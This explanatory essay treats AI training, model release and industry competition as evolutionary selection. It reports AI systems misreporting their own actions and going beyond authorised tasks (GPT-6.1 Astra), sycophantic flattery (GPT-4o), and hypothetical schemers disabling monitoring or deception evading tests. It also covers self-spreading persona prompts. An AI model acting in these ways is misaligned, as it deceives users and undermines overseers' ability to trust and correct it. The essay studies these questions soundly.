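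One learning rule, the *natural policy gradient*, follows the replicator equation exactly if the model has a separate adjustable number for each behaviour and the steps are infinitely small. Ordinary gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much the numbers inside the model change, whereas natural gradient methods measure it by how much the probabilities change. With steps of a finite size η, the rule multiplies each share by exp(η × reward) and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this update in terms of the long-run value of each action. In the maths example, a step size of 1 would take the second share to 0.23, and 0.69 would take it to 0.18.

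Other rules match the replicator equation less closely. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) analyses a version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. This version takes the replicator form when its steps are very small and it uses the exact value of each action. In practice, it has to use estimates of those values.

The plain policy gradient, which doesn't make the natural gradient's correction, contains an extra factor. For the same idealised model, Hennes and colleagues give its equation as

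dpₐ/dt = pₐ [pₐ (rₐ − r̄) − Σ p_b² (r_b − r̄)]

where the sum runs over all behaviours b. The extra pₐ inside the bracket means that a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is, as well as on its reward. In the maths example, the replicator equation has the second share rising at an initial rate of 0.09, while the plain gradient gives 0.016. If the share had started at 0.001, the plain gradient would be about 500 times slower than the replicator equation.

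This can make it hard for a model to recover a behaviour it has dropped. Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by making the same choice as an opponent. In their version, the learner can also forfeit. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 of 100 rounds and then tails. By round 40 the learner has almost stopped playing tails, so the plain gradient is slow to bring it back. An algorithm that follows a discrete version of the replicator equation switches to tails much sooner.

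The replicator equation and the plain gradient also differ when two behaviours earn the same reward. The replicator equation leaves the ratio between them unchanged. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that with the plain gradient, if both earn the highest reward available, the behaviour that started out more common increases its share relative to the other. An early lead can therefore determine which behaviour a model ends up with.

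Reinforcement learning involves selection among behaviours, but only in a limited sense. A behaviour is an interactor because it succeeds or fails when graded. The tendency to produce it persists in the weights, but that tendency gets stronger rather than leaving offspring. A process can fit the mathematics of selection without any reproduction. Frank points out that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, has the same form. For example, a detective who finds a footprint multiplies each suspect's probability by how well the suspect fits the print, then rescales the results. A real network also has no separate number for each behaviour. Many behaviours share the same weights, so rewarding one can strengthen or weaken others that the grader never scored.

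### Motives that come along with rewarded behaviour

Rewarding a behaviour may also strengthen whatever in the AI produced it. The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris based their *behavioral selection model*, proposed in 2025, on this idea. Its unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, something inside the AI, such as a motive or a habit of reasoning, that drives the AI's choices. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes during training lead to it influencing what the AI does once in use. The obvious way to gain this influence is to earn reward.

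The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several patterns that could succeed. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence in deployment, or something that leads to it, such as reward, for its own sake. *Schemers* pursue influence because it would help with some other long-term goal. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims that training happened to reinforce, such as pleasing the user or writing code that passes only the particular tests it is given.

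Suppose a grader rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. In the idealised case, all of these patterns produce the same programs, and all of them cheat when cheating increases the reward, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. They may behave differently once the model is in use. A schemer might disable the systems that people use to monitor it, while a kludge of habits tuned to training problems is unlikely to produce a competent plan for such an unfamiliar task.

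A motive that accompanies rewarded behaviour without contributing to it can spread for the same reason that a useless gene can spread if it sits close to a useful one on a chromosome, which geneticists call hitchhiking. When two motives lead to equally rewarded behaviour, the replicator equation leaves their ratio unchanged, while the plain gradient can widen any existing gap between them. The behavioral selection model therefore narrows down the motives that a trained AI might have, but choosing among the remaining ones requires knowing what the AI was like before training.

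Barzdukas and colleagues built a small demonstration, which they describe as a special case of the model. They gave Google's Gemma 3 1B two sets of multiple-choice questions, identical except for the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first trained Gemma to imitate two characters. Alice answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name. After this stage, Gemma answered as Alice or Bob about equally often.

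The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers regardless of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's score. Its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same. The grader had never rewarded refusing to answer B questions, but the refusals spread because they were a habit of Alice's and Alice did well on A.

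In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used years as the labels. They trained the model on three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later. Most of the examples came from the 2024 policy. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after a further round on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. None of the three policies answered those questions, so selection among them could not produce the right behaviour. Gradient descent could in principle have built a new policy that answered them, but it didn't in these runs.

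These results show that an unrewarded habit can hitchhike, but the researchers had deliberately tied the habits to the characters. Training on names and labels may also have made the bundles unusually easy to select whole. When the researchers marked the two policies by the language of their reasoning, English or Chinese, instead of by name, training sometimes failed to select the whole bundle. After training that favoured the Chinese policy, the model occasionally went back to English on the other questions, and it still answered a few of them correctly. Alice also has no motive in any demanding sense, so the experiment tests how dispositions spread, but not whether a scheming motive would spread the same way.

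Ordinary models may contain something like Alice and Bob. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Eliciting an existing character is like selection among the peppered moths, which changed only the proportions of existing types. Refining it is more like the change in the finches' beaks, except that gradient descent can reshape a character without a population.

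The follow-up post on behavioral selection warns that the model omits an AI's reflection on its own motives, which may be the main influence on them. It also notes that much of human motivation comes from culture and is not explained by selection among our ancestors. Its author expects the same of AI motivation once systems can remember, communicate and keep learning while in use.

### Training with a real population

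Some training methods select among competing variants. As Frank describes it, the evolution strategy CMA-ES scatters variants around the current settings, scores each one, and moves the centre towards the best. It uses only the scores and needs no gradient. It is designed to keep the variants spread out, so that selection doesn't run out of variation as it can in a herd.

*Population-based training* combines selection with gradient descent. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed it at DeepMind (*Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, 2017) to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size that engineers normally have to fix before training. Several models train in parallel with different hyperparameters. After enough steps, the algorithm compares each model with the rest. If one is doing badly, the algorithm can overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with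 those of a better model. It then alters the copied hyperparameters at random, and training continues.

All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here, and both terms of the Price equation contribute to the change. Suppose two models score 60 and 80. The algorithm copies the second over the first, and this selection raises the average from 70 to 80. Gradient descent then adds 5 points to each copy, which raises the average to 85 and belongs in the equation's second term.

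Jaderberg and colleagues use a simple problem to show what copying adds. The true score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero. Two models start with x and y at 0.9. One model's settings let it improve only x, and the other's only y, so each gets stuck at about 0.4 when working alone. If one model can copy the other's weights and then change its settings, it can keep the progress already made on x and work on y. On real tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues report that the method led to faster learning and better final scores in video games, and improved results in machine translation and image generation.

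The score used for selection can also differ from the one that gradient descent improves. A translation model might learn by predicting words, while the algorithm chooses which models to copy by the quality of whole translations. Developers choose both scores, so population-based training is a form of breeding, though it is fast and doesn't require anyone to inspect the models.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

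Population-based training copies and changes the weights, whereas the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and evolves the software around them. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses tests instead.

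The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a body of code that gives the model instructions and tools for working on software. The system begins with one simple agent in an archive and then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, and so are agents with fewer children.
2. Have the parent examine records of its own performance and propose a new feature.
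3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The agents developed better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The main results, in percentages of problems solved, were:

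| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with the language model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with the language model changed to o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The language models in these runs are now old, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison. The third and fourth rows show that the improvements were in the code, because they remained when the researchers put a different model inside the agent. The code is therefore the replicator. The interactor is the whole agent, code and language model together, since neither can solve a problem alone. The language model writes the changes to the code, so the variation isn't random, but the model's weights stay the same throughout.

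Some of the measured gain was luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems that the system used for selection, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both. The highest scorer in a large group tends to be lucky as well as good. Even so, the last row of the table, which shows results on a benchmark the agent had not evolved on, suggests that most of the improvement was real.

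Agents stay in the archive, and any of them can become a parent many rounds later, including one that scored worse than its own parent. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two such drops in score. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, the results were worse, because one bad change held back everything after it. Results were also worse when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving code, including their own.

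Researchers disagree about whether this is still breeding. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think the Darwin Gödel Machine moves AI development closer to an ecosystem, in which selection arises without human control, partly because the system improves its own ability to write code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to their paper, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers that people chose the benchmarks and that performance on them largely determines which agents reproduce.

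Boudry has the better case for this system, because Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rule for choosing parents, and the agents can't change it. But one of the requirements would exist even without a breeder, because an agent that breaks its own ability to edit code can't produce descendants, whatever its benchmark score. Later systems give the agents more control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one, Hyperagents, in which the agents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. People then have less control over how variants arise, but it is still breeding as long as people decide which variants reproduce.

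## Which model versions and characters are kept

Training produces many sets of weights, most of which never reach a customer. Those that do still have to attract users, and the developer eventually withdraws them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that different people control these stages. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that even if companies select for docility, platforms may later select for "engagement, virality, or evasion of filters".

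### From candidate to retirement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose its updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Engineers tried many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one candidate. The candidate went through automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks", and safety tests could stop the release. If the candidate passed, a small number of users received it in an *A/B test*, which compares how people rate and use the new and current versions. OpenAI then decided whether to give it to everyone.

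Customers can choose among released versions, but many accept the default. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations move to the newest models automatically and can turn on some older ones for a limited time. A new version therefore gains many of its predecessor's users whether or not they prefer it.

The developer also decides which versions to retire. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. A developer can therefore retire an old version that users still like, simply to save the cost of serving it.

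| Stage | Who chooses | Main criteria | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers | Separate tests of each change | Changes to the training recipe |
| Internal review | Evaluators and safety staff | Test scores, safety limits, personal judgment | A candidate version |
| A/B test | A sample of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, amount of use | The candidate or the current version |
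| Release | The developer | The earlier results, and pressure from rivals | A version to offer everyone |
| Uptake | Customers and their administrators | Usefulness, manner, price, the default setting | A version, or the character they meet in it |
| Retirement | The developer | Cost and remaining use | A version to withdraw |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, and all users had it by the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

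OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This can happen without any signal going wrong. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the flattering one gets 0.66, so training favours honesty. If ratings make up two-fifths, the scores become 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours flattery. The two answers score equally when ratings make up a third of the total reward.

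The later stages of selection should have caught the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

User approval influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then as a criterion in the A/B test. A test that relies partly on thumbs-up ratings is a poor check on a model that has learned to earn them. The vibe checks were more independent of user approval, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

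This episode is limited evidence of how much users prefer flattery. The A/B test compared whole versions, and the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, which users may have liked for their own sake. OpenAI published no figures from the test, and said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". To isolate the effect of flattery, an experimenter would have to show people answers that differed only in how flattering they were.

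In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys praise at first may later tire of it or come to depend on it, and a thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't show which will happen. A reader commenting on Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay about characters that users met in ChatGPT, wrote that flattery works better on people who don't know that the model flatters everyone. If so, people prefer flattery partly because they misunderstand what the praise means, and this preference could weaken as they learn more.

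Müller, Steels and Szathmáry could cite this case as an example of users selecting for a trait that the developer didn't want. Boudry's general answer to such examples is that breeding normally involves many human selectors. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices, often without a plan, and dogs became so varied because those people had different tastes. He compares AI that people select for its ability to hold attention with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and argues that the harm comes from human motives such as profit.

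The comparison with an unplanned breeder fits GPT-4o better than the cigarette comparison, because OpenAI says it didn't intend the flattery, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down were rating an answer, and had no reason to think about what sort of character their clicks would produce. People controlled every stage, so this was breeding, but breeding can produce traits that nobody intended.

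### Did GPT-4o's defenders want its weights or its character?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Lopez describes users mourning GPT-4o as they would a friend or a lover. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers within days, after what The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as strong resistance from users.

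In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company used this feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that the improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day.

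That percentage is weaker evidence of preference than it seems. GPT-4o had returned only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, the total includes many people who couldn't choose it. Subscribers also had to select it deliberately, since the newest model was the default.

OpenAI's response makes more sense if users wanted the character, which another set of weights could reproduce, than if they wanted those particular weights. The name "GPT-4o" had already referred to several sets of weights. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new training, so anyone who had used it since its launch in May 2024 had been through several changes of weights. Users couldn't inspect the weights, so they had to judge by the model's behaviour whether they were still talking to the same thing. Lopez notes that when GPT-4o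 came back in August, many suspected they had been given a weaker form of it.

Some users, however, were not satisfied with a similar character. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were making their own replacements days before the retirement. There are two ways to do this without the weights file. A home-made app could use the original model through OpenAI's API, the paid connection for other programs, which still offered GPT-4o. Someone could also instruct a different model to talk like GPT-4o, which would keep only its manner.

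OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that existing chats would continue with newer models, so losing old conversations can't explain why users objected to the retirement. The way ChatGPT answered did change, which on balance suggests that most defenders wanted GPT-4o's character, and wanted a closer match to it than GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 provided. A better test would be a blind trial in which users chatted with both the old weights and a close imitation. The users who protested in public were probably the most attached, so their reasons may not be typical.

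Users described what they missed about GPT-4o's style, and engineers tried to recreate it in models that may not have had any of GPT-4o's weights. The style was therefore passed on more by imitation than by direct copying. OpenAI removed one of these models, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

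### A version that OpenAI rejected

OpenAI can also reject a version before the public uses it. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the following month. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests GPT-6.1 did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

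GPT-6.1 was also less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to find the right balance between persistence and staying within scope. Suppose an agent repairing a program finds that it needs a file on a locked server. A lazy agent gives up, a persistent one may look for another way in, and one that respects its limits asks for permission. A test that counted only finished repairs would favour the persistent agent, much as a breeder who counts only each hen's own eggs may favour aggressive hens.

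Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would keep the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. If OpenAI kept to its plan, the two versions share a base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra retains much of what GPT-6.1 Astra had learned.

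In April 2025, good results with users outweighed testers' doubts. OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Its handling of GPT-6.1 is consistent with that promise, but one case doesn't show how firm the new rule is. OpenAI had other reasons for caution at the time, since it was already under scrutiny over agents that had broken into outside computer systems. Its account of the model also relies on its own tests.

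Boudry argues that deception currently lowers an AI's fitness, because laboratories respond by retraining the model and selecting against the trait in later releases. GPT-6.1 is an example, since its inaccurate reports contributed to the decision not to release it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that deception undermines people's ability to tell which systems are safe. A model that misreported its actions more skilfully might have passed the tests. Rejecting models caught deceiving testers makes deception rarer if the tests catch most of it, but otherwise makes it harder to detect.

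### Characters that spread through prompts

A character can also pass from one model to another without a developer choosing it. Lopez searched Reddit and a few other sites by hand and found many accounts in which ChatGPT users said they had "awakened" a personality in the model. These characters, which Lopez calls "Spiral Personas", had a lot in common, including a preoccupation with spirals, a liking for alchemical symbols and claims of self-awareness. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase around the start of April 2025, mostly involving GPT-4o.

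The characters and their users produced material that could start the process again. A *seed* is a short prompt that users can paste into a chatbot to bring out a character of this general type. A *spore* is a longer record of one character that lets a user revive it in a new conversation or in another company's model. Users posted both online, along with manifestos, many of which had the stated purpose of getting into the training data of future models.

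A simple cycle of copying would work like this:

1. A user pastes a seed into a chatbot, which begins to write in the character's voice.
2. The user and the character write new seeds together.
3. The user posts the new seeds online.
4. Other people paste them into the same model or a different one.

Nobody has to change any weights for this to happen. When the text reaches another model, the character moves by horizontal transfer.

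Lopez regards the character as the agent and the model as the material it lives in. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to her essay, argues that the replicator is instead a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. On this view, the character is more like a symptom. The distinction matters in practice because a character can be friendly, even sincerely, while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm people. In Hull's terms, the seed's text is the replicator and the character is an interactor, since its success with the user affects whether anyone copies the text.

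The text of a seed can be copied exactly, but the character it produces varies. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a character of the right kind about half the time. She also asked several models to interpret a message one character had written in emoji and other symbols. Most of the interpretations shared broad themes, such as awareness, community and not confining thought, but they differed widely in detail. Claude Sonnet 4's answers denied that the message meant anything, though Lopez thinks one of them showed that the denial was false. She judges that some meaning gets through but the fidelity is "rather poor", so a lineage that relied on such messages would probably lose much of its content within a few steps.

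*Persona Parasitology* applies a prediction from the study of parasites. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship does best if the user stays well enough to keep talking. One that spreads through training data needs the user only to upload a manifesto, so it can do more harm without reducing its chances of spreading. If selection is at work, different strains should therefore specialise in different routes of transmission. The essay expected this to become visible within about a year and said that characters that still looked much the same in late 2026 would count against strong selection. It also expected traits that help the pattern spread, such as requests for continuity, to last longer than decorative traits such as spirals. The forecast may fail for other reasons, since users can mix patterns freely, models disappear within months, and developers can change the conditions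 at any time, for instance by filtering this material out of training data.

The evidence for any of this is weak. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, but had no comparison group and didn't report how many cases fitted. She could easily find people who posted about their chatbots, but not those who tried a seed once and forgot about it. She inferred the use of GPT-4o partly from circumstantial evidence, and she says it isn't clear what she was looking at.

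Lopez's evidence is also consistent with similar characters arising without copying. Some users were upset to find that other people had apparently stolen the insights they had reached with their AI, but Lopez concludes that the themes arose independently in most cases. If thousands of people talk to the same model about consciousness, and the model tends to drift towards spirals, the resulting characters will resemble each other even if none descends from another. Selection among seeds requires that some seeds leave more copies than others because of how they differ, and nobody in this debate has measured this. A researcher could start by putting a small, harmless peculiarity into some seeds and looking for it in later ones.

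The commenter who wrote about flattery thinks Lopez leaves out the most important cause, the users' beliefs. People who think they have met a conscious being in trouble have an ordinary reason to post its messages. The commenter says that describing them as hosts is like describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Another reader replied that a claim can spread whether or not it is true. That is correct, but psychology is still needed, because a seed's fitness depends on what makes people want to pass it on.

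Lopez answers that good motives don't settle whether a relationship is parasitic, since an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too. She uses the word "parasite" only where she sees harm to the user. She judges most cases harmful but describes some as harmless or helpful. Readers can't check this judgment because she withheld most details of the users' beliefs to protect the users from hostile attention.

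Selection among seeds is closer to unguided than anything in OpenAI's release process. A person still has to paste or post each copy, but no one oversees the population of seeds or decides what it should become. Developers have much less control over this copying than over their weights. Even if OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it can't recall the seeds that people have saved.

### Weights in storage

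Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily in-house. The company's reasons include the wishes of users who value a particular model, research on older models, and the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

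A stored file survives, but it leaves no descendants unless someone runs it, trains it further or uses it as a teacher. The company may make backups, but it does so for popular and unpopular models alike. A policy of keeping every released version therefore doesn't select among them, and in the Price equation the covariance between a released model's traits and whether it is kept is zero. The nearest biological comparison is a seed in a vault, which can be stored for decades while the plants outside go on evolving. Like the seed, the weights could return to use, and Anthropic says it wants to keep that possibility open.

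Anthropic has already made one exception for Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024 and formally retired on 5 January 2026. The model remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service and by request through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that it chose this model partly because many users and researchers loved its character, which it describes as sensitive, playful and "prone to philosophical monologues". Opus 3 therefore still has running instances, but they are copies of the same weights, not new versions. Anthropic also arranged for it to publish weekly essays for at least three months. If a later model is trained on these essays, it could pick up some of Opus 3's character even if the weights never leave the company.

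Preserving the weights file may also fail to preserve anything that could benefit from it. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of promising to preserve weights, compares this to storing a dead person's DNA and later using it to create new people. Those people might have good lives, but the person who died would not be one of them. Unlike DNA, weights encode a model's psychology as well as the means of building it. But the essay argues that an exact double of you in a distant galaxy, with your psychology and your DNA, wouldn't count as your survival either.

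The essay distinguishes the model from two other things that might have interests of their own. One is the model running on a particular piece of hardware. The other is a *thread*, the sequence of running models that handles one conversation, possibly across several machines. Keeping one copy of the weights preserves the model but doesn't obviously preserve a running model or a thread, and keeping every machine as it was would be too expensive.

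Storing a model also carries risk. The essay quotes Olle Häggström, who imagines a company discovering that a model it has released is extremely dangerous, for example because it can help people build biological weapons. He argues that keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. The stored version could then begin to multiply again without its developer's consent.

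## Developers as competing units

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released another version within two months. Astra was a dead end, but the company carried on, which suggests that selection in AI can also be described by treating the company as the individual and its models as some of its traits. Discarding a model is then no more a death than a stag shedding his antlers, which he regrows every year. On this description, when customers leave one AI developer for another, the company they leave fails as a whole, including its models, prices, sales staff and safety rules.

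If selection acts mostly among the models inside a company, managers who want careful models can have them. But those managers may end up running smaller companies if selection acts mostly among companies.

### How companies reproduce

Companies only partly meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ, and some do better than others, but they rarely reproduce. A successful company mostly grows and stays in business. Boudry and Friederich count growth without clear acts of reproduction as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, and give empires as an example.

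The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter suggested in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that companies pass on *routines*, their settled ways of setting prices, testing products or deciding what to research. A routine outlasts the people who follow it because they teach it to new staff. When a profitable company expands, its routines govern more of the industry. Less profitable companies look for better routines, often by imitating their rivals. In Hull's terms, the routine is the replicator and the company is the interactor. An AI developer's routines include its training recipe and its rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

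People also carry routines between companies. Anthropic began as a spin-off founded by former OpenAI employees who already knew how OpenAI trained large models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes deliberately using the job market to spread routines. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a safety routine can spread through the industry without any company growing or shrinking. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

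### Selection within and between companies

Selection can favour one kind of model inside every company and another in the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies run 100 instances each. Both offer a cautious model version, which asks before doing anything its user hasn't authorised, and a reckless one, which doesn't. In the first company 80 instances are cautious, and in the second 20 are, so half of all instances are cautious.

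Within each company, the cautious version multiplies 1.2 times as fast as the reckless one, perhaps because managers prefer it. Its share rises from 80% to (0.8 × 1.2) ÷ (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2), or 82.8%, in the first company and from 20% to 23.1% in the second. The second company grows from 100 instances to 300, while the first stays at 100. The industry now runs about 83 + 69 = 152 cautious instances out of 400, so the cautious version's industry-wide share has fallen from 50% to 38% even though its share rose in both companies.

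The Price equation separates the two effects if companies take the place of individuals, an approach that *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out for groups in general:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the cautious share in company i, Δpᵢ is the change in that share, and wᵢ is the factor by which the company grows. The covariance measures selection between companies, and the last term covers selection within them.

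The growth factors are 1 and 3, so the average is 2. The first company is 0.3 above average in caution and 1 below average in growth, and the second is the reverse, so the covariance is −0.3. The last term is (1 × 0.028 + 3 × 0.031) ÷ 2, or about 0.06. Dividing the covariance and the last term by the average growth of 2 gives a loss of 15 percentage points from selection between companies and a gain of 3 points from selection within them, which add up to the fall of 12 points.

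If the second company had grown by about 22% instead of tripling, its growth would have cancelled the gains inside both companies and left the overall share at 50%. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that one can repeat the step for any number of nested levels, so an analyst could also group companies by country and ask whether the countries with cautious companies are growing.

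The effect of companies' growth on the result also depends on how much the companies differ. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) weights each level by its share of the total variance. In this example, 36% of the variance in caution lies between the two companies and the rest within them. If the companies had imitated each other until their cautious shares were 55% and 45%, only 1% of the variance would lie between them, and the same tripling would lower the overall cautious share by 2.5 points. The gains inside the companies would add about 4.5 points, so caution would spread. Imitation therefore weakens selection between companies, as it does between lineages of models, but it doesn't determine whether the companies converge on caution or on recklessness.

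### A model of a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model to examine whether taking or skipping safety precautions would spread among AI companies, because there was little data on competition in AI. In the basic version, companies compete in pairs to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, which takes W rounds of development at normal speed. The winner gets a large prize, B, and the companies also share a smaller profit in every round.

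A safe company pays a cost each round for its precautions. An unsafe company saves that cost and works s times as fast, but it runs a risk, p, of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. In any round, someone may also discover its unsafe behaviour, in which case it earns nothing from that round's products.

In the model, strategies spread by imitation. Each of 100 companies compares its average payoff with another's, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the first is to adopt the other's strategy. No company grows or goes bankrupt, so the model includes the copying of routines that Nelson and Winter described but not the unequal growth in the two-company example.

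If the prize is large and close, the other payments hardly matter. Suppose that unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% risk of disaster. The payoffs per round, as multiples of B/W, are then:

| Company's strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In a simple model of two AI companies racing for a prize worth 1, two safe companies split the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe company always beats a safe one and finishes 1.5 times as fast, but it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe company gets nothing. Two unsafe companies split that 0.6 and get 0.3 each. Each company therefore does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were safe than if both cut corners.

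Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones when ½ > (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/s

For safety to win out through imitation, the safe row of the table has to add up to more than the unsafe row. That requires ½ > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make companies develop safely without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and gives companies higher average payoffs. Between the two thresholds, imitation leads companies to a result that is worse for all of them, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range.

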